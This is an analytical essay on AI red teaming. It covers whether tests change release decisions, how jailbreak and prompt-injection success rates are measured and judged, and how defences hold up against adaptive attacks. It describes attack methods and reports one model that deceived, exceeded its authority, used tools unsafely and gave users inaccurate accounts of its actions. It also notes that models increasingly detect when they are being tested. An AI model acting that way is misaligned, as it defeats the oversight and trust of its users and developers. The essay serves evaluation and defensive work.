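Some of the difference between AI systems and web applications could also reflect how new the AI systems are. A company may have tested its website every year for a decade and repaired the worst flaws along the way, while its AI assistant is getting its first test. CyberCX suggests that companies are adopting AI without the security controls they apply to other technology, which could also explain the difference. But its announcement doesn't include the number of AI tests, so readers can't judge how much chance might have affected the 50% figure.

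CyberCX found severe flaws more often in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing staff accounts and permissions, than in AI applications. Shadow AI Watch reports that 78% of CyberCX's Active Directory assessments found one.

Cobalt, another testing company, found a similar pattern in its clients' systems. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that testers rated 32% of their AI findings as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Cobalt counted individual flaws and CyberCX counted tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Both firms also sell security testing and draw their data from clients who chose to buy it. Their results still show that skilled testers often find serious flaws in AI systems, including some that the owners had not fixed before the test.

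### Whether the results change decisions

Finding a flaw is useful only if someone acts on it, and none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had stopped a release. More recent evidence suggests that testing can affect how companies release their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could give beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

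OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes exceeded its authority. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

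OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, which was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It was also less prone than before to become "lazy" on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions. OpenAI announced the decision just before its annual developer conference, on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. These evaluations were not theatre, judged by whether a bad result can change a decision.

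The tests may not have been red teaming, though. The news reports call them internal safety and alignment tests, and none describes testers posing as attackers or trying to provoke the failures. An ordinary evaluation could reveal that a model exceeds its authority while doing an assigned task. OpenAI may also have used adversarial methods, but the published accounts all draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report and don't establish that it did. The case is good evidence that safety testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence that red teaming can.

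Other pressures may have contributed to the decision, and without them the same test results might have led to a different one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the same week, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test that summer.

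OpenAI planned to keep the model's underlying system and train it further for use in later versions of GPT-6. Whether the extra training corrects the behaviour will matter more to users than the cancelled launch date.

### The critics' reply

Critics can accept nearly all of these findings and still doubt that they make anyone much safer. Microsoft's testers often succeeded with simple tricks, and the competition's entrants successfully attacked every model. If almost any determined group can break almost any system, a report listing some flaws shows that the testers did some work but gives little idea of how many flaws remain.

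The competition results support this concern. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as the contest went on. The steady success rate doesn't prove that participants kept finding new flaws, because they could reuse a successful template in another scenario.

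Defenders of red teaming reply that it doesn't have to find every flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that the work will never be complete, and cite research suggesting that a long enough prompt can draw out any answer a model has some chance of giving. They argue that repeated rounds of attack and repair can make a system cost more to break than an attacker would gain. On that view, a model that takes 200 attempts per successful attack is usefully safer than one that takes 12, even though neither is safe from a patient attacker.

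Critics reply that a company can measure the effort an attack takes only from the attackers who took part in the test. A criminal might have more time or a better idea. The model may also behave differently after the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test that finds nothing is therefore harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw.

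Some people who sell testing partly agree with the critics. In CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), Liam O'Shannessy, who heads the firm's testing practice in Victoria, Australia, was asked whether companies overwhelmed by vulnerabilities should buy more penetration tests. He said he would "love to say" yes, but that they needed a broader approach, including systems designed to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A low refund limit, for example, would protect the shop even against an attack none of its testers had thought of.

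## Whether red-team results can be measured and compared

Gray Swan's competition could rank 13 models because every model faced the same scenarios and the same rules for what counted as a successful attack. Most published attack success rates come from tests that have much less in common. If one developer reports a rate of 3% and a rival reports 8%, the first model may not be safer, although a buyer would naturally assume it is.

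Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that conclusions drawn from comparing red-team results are often unsupported. They examined well-known studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Some of these studies compared unlike quantities, and others measured the right quantity badly.

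### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the figures as estimates for a wider population. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part.

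An attack success rate is also an estimate of how often real attackers will succeed. When testers succeed in 12 of 1,000 attempts on the shop's refund assistant, the 1.2% rate is a reliable estimate for real fraudsters only if the testers' attacks resemble theirs.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to write down a *probabilistic threat model*. Like an ordinary threat model, it covers the attacker's resources and access. It also defines exactly what counts as success and describes how often each kind of harmful request comes up. For the shop, success might mean that money leaves the account for an order that doesn't qualify for a refund.

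The mix of requests matters because a success rate is an average. Suppose e-mails with hidden instructions fool the assistant 20% of the time, and every other trick works 1% of the time. The overall rate for the same assistant is then 2.9% if hidden instructions make up a tenth of the test, and 10.5% if they make up half.

Testers also have to say what their attack success rate measures. Many jailbreak studies use the term for the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. That figure tends to rise as testers make more attempts per request.

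### One attempt against 392

One study examined by Chouldechova and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded 31% of the time. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded 89% of the time. The original researchers concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

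For each request, the first method produced one answer, while the second produced 392, eight from each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring program picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and a judge decided whether it counted as harmful. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 would be 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

The 89% and 31% figures therefore can't show which method works better. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 strings that the first method tries on the way to its final one.

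They also tested how much the settings themselves mattered. Using two sizes of Llama 2, they drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each combination of settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20% under almost every combination, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random.

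Higher temperatures spread the risk across more requests. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, so the average success rate hardly changed. But a request with a 2% chance of succeeding per answer has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 answers.

Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature and without a jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but a new method's success rate means little unless it clearly beats repetition.

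Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect when they sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded on a single attempt, according to any of their three judges. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to the judge with the most detailed criteria, and about 42% did according to an informal check by one of the researchers.

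The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited each method to five answers per request, the science-fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. All three models in the study were small and the researchers claim no statistical significance, so the results illustrate a problem with comparing attacks but don't reliably rank them.

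### What "passed" means for the refund assistant

Suppose each independent attempt to trick the shop's assistant has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 35 attempts has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop's testers make 20 attempts, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that all of them fail, and the shop would then receive a clean report on an assistant that a persistent fraudster would probably beat.

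This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats attacks on a series of randomly chosen requests separately from repeated attempts at one request. The chance of success can differ greatly between the two. If the shop handles 25 kinds of refund claim and the assistant is weak on just one, where half of all attempts succeed, the average success rate across all 25 is still 2%. A fraudster who picks a kind at random for each of 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one refund. One who picks a single kind at random and uses it for all 100 attempts has a 4% chance. One who tries every kind four times has a 94% chance.

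Now suppose the testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. It would be tempting to report a success rate of zero, but a system with a low rate can also survive 300 attempts by luck. To find how high the true rate could plausibly be, the testers can look for the rate at which a run of 300 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

The true success rate is probably no higher than about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. (A common shortcut for this bound is to divide three by the number of attempts.) At 1%, a fraudster with 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting a refund. To claim with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the shop would need nearly 6,000 test attempts without a success.

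The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test. If the 300 e-mails came from a published collection, the result covers only e-mails like those. A larger collection would lower the upper bound, but it could still miss a weakness that only newly written attacks expose, just as the recycled attacks missed one in Claude Opus 4.5.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 e-mails were ten e-mails, each reworded 30 times, and the versions of each e-mail tended to succeed or fail together, the testers would have learned little more than they could from ten attempts. When all ten attempts fail, the upper bound is about 26%.

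### Requests that were never harmful

A test can also go wrong because its requests don't match the harm it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak, and at least 80% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the developers' policies don't prohibit under any reasonable reading.

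The original study highlighted its political activities category, where jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in the category with the policy probably in force at the time. They found that only one answer would have been a clear violation, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* write campaign material rather than asking it to write some.

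Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time for hate speech and 30% for fraud, the model may be worse at resisting fraud, or the fraud requests may have been harder to refuse. Test designers rarely try to make the categories equally difficult. The comparison would be sound if both sets of requests were fairly sampled from what users ask, because the rates would then measure how often each harm occurs in practice.

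### When the judge is wrong

Even a well-designed test depends on whoever decides which attacks worked. A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as one, and the reported rate combines both errors:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can report mostly false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts on the refund assistant produce an improper refund. A judge that reads only the conversation catches 90% of them, or 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failed attempts, or 49. The report will list 67 successes, a rate of 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of them will be false alarms.

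Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and a tester collects 100 harmless answers to one request, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. A study that counts a request as broken after a single flagged answer would then report an attack success rate near 100%, even if every answer was harmless.

Judges can also favour one system over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

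| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would wrongly conclude that System A is safer. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't help, because it is the same for both systems. The buyer would need the judge's rate of each kind of error for each system.

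The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a judge that followed fixed rules found that attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even bigger gap between judges. One of their attacks translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. A judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers were merely the request translated back into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't help anyone do harm.

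None of the judges in Nguyen and colleagues' study was always stricter than the others, so readers can't simply adjust for strictness. The third judge, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% and the science-fiction attack at zero, while the language model scored the science-fiction attack at 37.3%. The researchers had no independent labels for the answers, so they can't say which judge was right in each case.

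*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that models gave under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to make the same mistakes, so a vote among several judges didn't solve the problem.

The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. However, reported success rates are based on flagged answers, so errors among them directly affect those rates. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

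Better judges will involve trade-offs. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the single verdict with several simpler tasks. The method is designed to avoid false alarms, even though it will miss some real jailbreaks as a result. That suits a researcher who wants to compare attacks without inflating the results. A shop looking for fraud might prefer a judge that flags too much, as long as someone checks the flagged cases. When the harm leaves a record, such as a refund in the payment ledger, testers can avoid much of the problem by checking that record.

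### A snapshot of the system

Even if the shop uses realistic attacks, states the number of attempts and judges success by the ledger, its result describes only one version of the assistant, attacked by one team under one set of conditions. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a red-team result as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and warns against treating it as an assurance of safety. Its post is based on a workshop it held with people from universities, government and industry. A company that says it will red-team a model "for safety" is promising to look for problems, but people often hear a promise that the model will be safe.

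Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that a model has none. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, similarly warns that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. It cites earlier work in which red teams often missed bugs, particularly when they had limited access or resources. Results may also change when the developer updates the model, strengthens its safeguards or hires different testers. The testers' instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model can also affect what a team finds.

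A clean result is still some evidence that a system has no serious flaw, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to find one. Suppose the shop's manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw. If she hires a team with a 90% chance of finding such a flaw and it finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If the team had only a 30% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 41%. In practice, nobody knows a team's chance of finding an unknown flaw precisely, but its time, skill and access give some idea. A company that publishes a clean result without those details leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

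CSET goes further, saying that current red teaming of language models can't produce quantifiable results about their risks. That seems too strong. The competition produced useful figures about 13 models under known conditions, and 300 failed attempts put a limit on one kind of risk. CSET itself recommends more measurement, such as testing a model with and without its safeguards, and checking how much a prompt has to change to get past different versions of those safeguards. These results would help a developer see whether the safeguards had any effect, though they wouldn't guarantee safety.

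### When a number is unnecessary

Many red teamers would say these complaints miss the purpose of their work, which is to find failures nobody has thought of. They don't need to estimate how common those failures are. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that some red teaming should not produce measurements. It can instead serve as an "existence proof" that a system is capable of some bad behaviour. They also note that Anthropic has called red teaming a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

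This is a good defence of red teaming as a method of discovery. When Microsoft's testers found that an uploaded video could give an attacker access to internal systems, the company didn't need an attack success rate to decide whether to update the software. A team that had to use the same requests and number of attempts for every product would have less freedom to investigate unexpected behaviour. For this kind of work, a clear description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it are more useful than a success rate.

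The defence fails when a company uses an exploratory exercise to support a claim about how safe its product is. A decision to release the product is partly such a claim. One successful attack may be enough to delay a launch if the harm is severe, even if the company doesn't know how often such attacks succeed. But to launch because testers found few or no problems, the company has to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable. That requires some estimate of how often attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. It also requires a limit set beforehand, because otherwise "passed" has no fixed meaning. According to Bengio and colleagues, the safety frameworks that AI developers publish typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk, unlike the approaches used in aviation and nuclear power.

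Exploratory red-teaming also isn't enough for choosing between vendors. If one vendor's red team found 12 flaws and another's found 40, the second vendor may have a worse product or a better red team. Success rates are a better basis for comparison only if both products faced comparable requests with the same number of attempts, and the judge's errors were similar for both. Buyers can rarely check this from published reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that poor comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards because the original researchers didn't keep detailed enough records. A buyer would do better to run the same modest test on both products than to compare the vendors' own figures.

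Dated records can show that a company carried out the adversarial testing a rule requires, but if the company says the testing proves its system is secure, it needs evidence about the system. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, recommends a report whose summary warns that there is still no "security meter" for AI, and advises organisations to manage risk through good assurance processes. That advice is sensible, but following a process can become a formality, as it did for the testers in China who worked through keyword lists.

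The shop could defend a narrower claim. It could say that in September, 300 independent attempts using a named collection of attacks produced no improper refunds, according to the payment ledger, and that this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 1% for attacks of that kind. A customer or regulator could check each part of that claim and ask why the collection contained no attacks written specifically for the shop's assistant.

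## Whether fixes last once a flaw is found

The shop's claim about 300 failed attacks covers only the assistant it ran in September, and a repair can go out of date in the same way. Many flaws in AI systems are never repaired.

### How many flaws companies fix

The most detailed repair figures come from Cobalt, which sells the penetration tests that produce them. The *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, published jointly by the Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, analysed more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk flaws in their AI systems, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs was 77%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. It also claims that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one fixed, but a 38% resolution rate means about 1.6.

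The median repair time for high-risk AI flaws rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt considers this good news, because it believes teams that once fixed only the easy flaws have started on the hard ones. That could be right, since adding slow repairs raises the median even if easy ones take no longer than before. But Cobalt doesn't break the times down by difficulty, so easy repairs may have slowed too. The median also presumably excludes flaws that are still open.

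Customers often can't fix the flaw themselves. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, blames the low fix rate largely on problems inside the models, and advises companies to limit the data a model can reach instead of waiting for its developer to fix it.

Managers may not know how far behind their teams are. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* combines test records with a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. Of the leaders, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. It also found that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical flaws within three days, but Cobalt sells such programmes, and companies that buy them may already be better organised. None of these figures measures whether repaired flaws came back.

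### Why a repaired system can fail again

A company that rents a model doesn't control when it changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers update hosted models without telling customers or changing the version name. They tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each three to five times. In one case, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a silent change at the provider, but with so few runs it could also have been chance. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

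Announced upgrades can also bring back old problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked code written by successive versions of several model families. In three families, the gap between code that worked and code that was also secure widened in the middle version, then narrowed by the newest. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have missed this setback, which appeared when the researchers drew 50 answers per task but not when they drew one.

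Newer models are usually harder to attack with known methods, though. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer versions. An upgrade will therefore probably help the shop on average, but it may still reopen the flaw that let a stranger collect refunds, which can't be seen from an average success rate.

Changes on the shop's side matter as much. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a system can pass its tests and later get worse because somebody edited a prompt or updated the documents it searches, even if the application's code stays the same. New tools can also make an old weakness more expensive. If the shop connects its assistant to the gift-card system, a trick that used to produce only a strange reply might now let someone get a free gift card.

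Some fixes are too narrow from the start. Suppose the shop's filter blocks e-mails that contain the exact sentence its tester used. The filter will stop the original e-mail every time the shop resends it, but the model still follows instructions in customers' e-mails, so a fraudster who rewords the sentence may get paid.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

Zhou's framework, published in January 2026, separates *exploration* from *consolidation*. During exploration, people or programs look for failures in any way they like. During consolidation, the team picks the important failures and turns them into repeatable tests. Testers can then follow hunches and still measure results. Zhou based the framework on earlier research and on experience with an assistant in clinical-research software, and hasn't tested whether teams that use it have fewer failures.

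For the shop, the work after a tester wins an improper refund would go roughly like this:

1. Confirm the finding. A second tester repeats the attack on a fresh copy of the system and looks for the refund in the payment ledger.
2. Reduce it to a repeatable case. The team cuts the e-mail down to the part that matters and saves it with the order record, the model version, the assistant's instructions and its list of tools.
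3. Define the failure and the judge. Here, the attack succeeds if the ledger shows a refund for an order that doesn't qualify.
4. Run the case many times, because the model's answers vary. Five runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.
5. Set a release threshold before anyone sees the results, and decide what happens if the assistant misses it.
6. Rerun the case after every change.

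Companies can easily skip the fifth step. Zhou warns that even well-designed tests may not influence practice unless rules tie their results to actions, such as blocking a release. Chishti and colleagues propose a "compatibility gate" with a separate limit for each kind of risk, so that better formatting in an assistant's answers can't offset weaker fraud protection. They set their own limits by intuition and leave open how strict a limit should be and how many runs are enough.

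Zhou would rerun a frozen set of cases whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the main documents change. If the assistant can take actions, the cases also need rerunning when its tools change. The shop won't know when a silent update happens, so it also needs to test on a schedule. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones twice a year, with extra tests after significant changes. The guide offers these intervals as a starting point, cites no evidence for them, and promotes a Microsoft product that schedules the tests. On a quarterly schedule, the shop could miss a silent update for three months. Running its few worst cases every night would cost little and shorten that delay.

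*RADE* (2026) proposes spotting such changes by measuring the share of saved requests whose outcome differs between two versions. If 12 of the shop's 200 saved e-mails move between "pay", "refuse" and "pass to staff", the drift is 6%, and somebody should read those 12, some of which may be improvements. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a refund the assistant still pays but in the wrong amount. Because answers vary from run to run, the shop should first compare the old version with itself to see how much drift occurs when nothing has changed.

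### Eight failures in 200, then two

Suppose 8 of 200 attacks on the assistant succeeded before a repair and 2 of 200 succeeded afterwards. The attack success rate fell from 4% to 1%, and the manager wants to announce a 75% improvement.

The usual check is a z-test, which compares the observed difference with the variation that chance alone would produce. If the repair had done nothing, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10 in 400, or 2.5%:

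z = (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ √(0.025 × 0.975 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.92

This result falls just short of statistical significance at the conventional 5% level, which requires a z of at least 1.96. The z-test also tends to overstate significance when failures are this rare. Fisher's exact test, which works better with small counts, gives a probability of about 10% for a difference this large arising by chance.

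This doesn't mean that the repair failed, because the test was too small to tell. Even if the repair really had cut the rate from 4% to 1%, a test with 200 attempts on each version would reach the 5% level only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the shop would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 420

independent attempts on each version, or 840 in all.

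In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases like this, which is also useful for release decisions. If the shop had set a failure limit of 2%, the repaired assistant's two failures in 200 attempts would be inconclusive. The observed rate is 1%, but the result is consistent with a true rate of about 3%, so the shop should run more attempts before it decides.

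Cost may limit how many checks a team can run. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The estimate of 100 runs fits a case where the team already knows the old version's success rate, for instance 90%. If the team had to measure both versions, it would need about 210 runs of each per scenario.

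Simpler tests cost far less. Bhardwaj's experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. At that price, the shop's 840 attempts would cost about $25. He also recommends sequential testing, in which the team checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once the answer is clear. In his experiments this cut the number of runs by 78%, though he was evaluating his own tool.

### How a fixed suite becomes a ritual

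A regression suite gets easier to pass over time even if the product gets no safer. Each time a saved attack succeeds, engineers change the system until the attack fails. They may adjust a filter to recognise that e-mail, or train a model on it. After a year, the assistant may pass all 200 cases because its developers built it around them, while fraudsters have been writing new e-mails. The shop still runs the suite because its release checklist requires it, but nobody expects the result to change a decision.

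The old cases can still catch a flaw that returns, but the shop needs new ones too. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a lasting regression set and on a fresh set of requests, and Microsoft likewise wants every scheduled test to include both the original attack scenarios and new ones. The shop could also withhold some of the new attacks from the engineers until after the release decision, so that nobody can build a filter for those specific attacks.

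Published defences against attacks have the same problem on a larger scale. Their developers often test them on public collections of old attacks, and some also use examples of those attacks to design the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences worked by adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on past attacks, filtering its inputs or outputs, or planting hidden signals to detect tampering.

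Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence that relied on training, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under the new attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected subset of the scenarios.

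These attackers had a lot of computing power, and in some tests they could see a filter's estimate of how likely each attempt was to be an attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how much effort it took to break each defence. Their results show that these defences don't stop a determined attacker, but a defence could still make attacks slower or more expensive. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

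Later work suggests that an attacker with fewer resources can still get past defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker a small budget and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. They tested ten defences against prompt injection on five models. One filter blocked every attack in the fixed benchmark on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on another, even when the attacks don't adapt.

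Some comparisons exaggerate how much worse defences do against adaptive attacks than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable, which must explain part of the difference.

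### Repairs outside the model

The defences that held up best in these later studies don't depend on recognising an attack. Ma and colleagues found that several defences that restrict what an agent can do still protected against adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a rule for keeping a known secret out of an answer is unusually easy to write, and no such rule exists for many harms.

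In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by changing how programs send queries, so that the database can't treat text from the form as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. Because language models can't separate instructions from data as cleanly, Narisetty and colleagues argue that the separation has to happen outside the model, at the point where it tries to act.

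Researchers tested one system of this kind, Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one attack template, and the researchers say it doesn't establish that such defences work in general. Other systems of this type have mostly been tested only on fixed benchmarks, which is also how the 12 broken defences got their good results.

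For the shop, this kind of repair would put the refund rules in the payment system. The refund tool would check the order database itself and reject any refund that doesn't qualify, whatever the assistant had read or agreed to. A new model or a reworded e-mail wouldn't weaken this check. The assistant could still give a customer wrong information. A programmer could also break the check by accident while updating the payment system, so it needs its own regression test.

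## Whether testing reaches risks beyond the single model

A tester is unlikely to suggest moving the refund rules into the payment system unless somebody has asked her to look at that system. Majumdar and colleagues argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams look for flaws in individual models and neglect what surrounds them, including the software and data a model depends on and the people who use it.

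Critics who say that red-teaming programmes test only the model don't count how many do so. The comparison by Sinha and colleagues supports their criticism, since none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming it covered reported an attack on a system's conventional software. Microsoft's red team is a counterexample, because it found a serious flaw in an outdated video program that had little to do with any model.

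### Two levels and seven stages

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work at two levels. In *micro-level* red teaming, testers attack the model to find its limits and unexpected capabilities. In *macro-level* red teaming, they question the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to its shutdown, and few of those questions would involve typing prompts.

| Stage | What a red team might ask at the shop |
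|---|---|
| Inception | Does the shop need a language model to pay refunds, or only to answer questions? |
| Design | Do the shop and its courier mean the same thing by "returned"? |
| Data | Do the past refund decisions that guide the assistant include unfair ones? |
| Development | Who could alter the outside code that the refund tool relies on? |
| Deployment | What happens to refunds if the order database fails on a busy day? |
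| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4%? |
| Retirement | Can the old assistant still reach the payment system after the shop replaces it? |

The design question could expose a harm that no test of the model would reveal. Suppose the assistant may refund an order once the courier's system marks it "returned", and the system does this when the customer prints a return label. A customer can print the label, keep the shoes and get her money back, even though the assistant has read the record correctly and followed the shop's policy. Someone who followed a parcel from the customer's door to the payment ledger might find the problem quickly.

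One objection is that companies already use the term "red teaming" for too many things, and this stretches it to cover the ordinary management question of whether a product should exist. Majumdar and colleagues would answer that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans, and that this purpose is lost when only finished products are tested. The shop needs someone to ask about the return label, whatever that work is called.

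A bigger weakness is that nobody has shown the two-level approach works better. Majumdar and colleagues propose it without a trial comparing teams that used it with teams that didn't. They acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and that tools for tracing a failure across several components still need to be built.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

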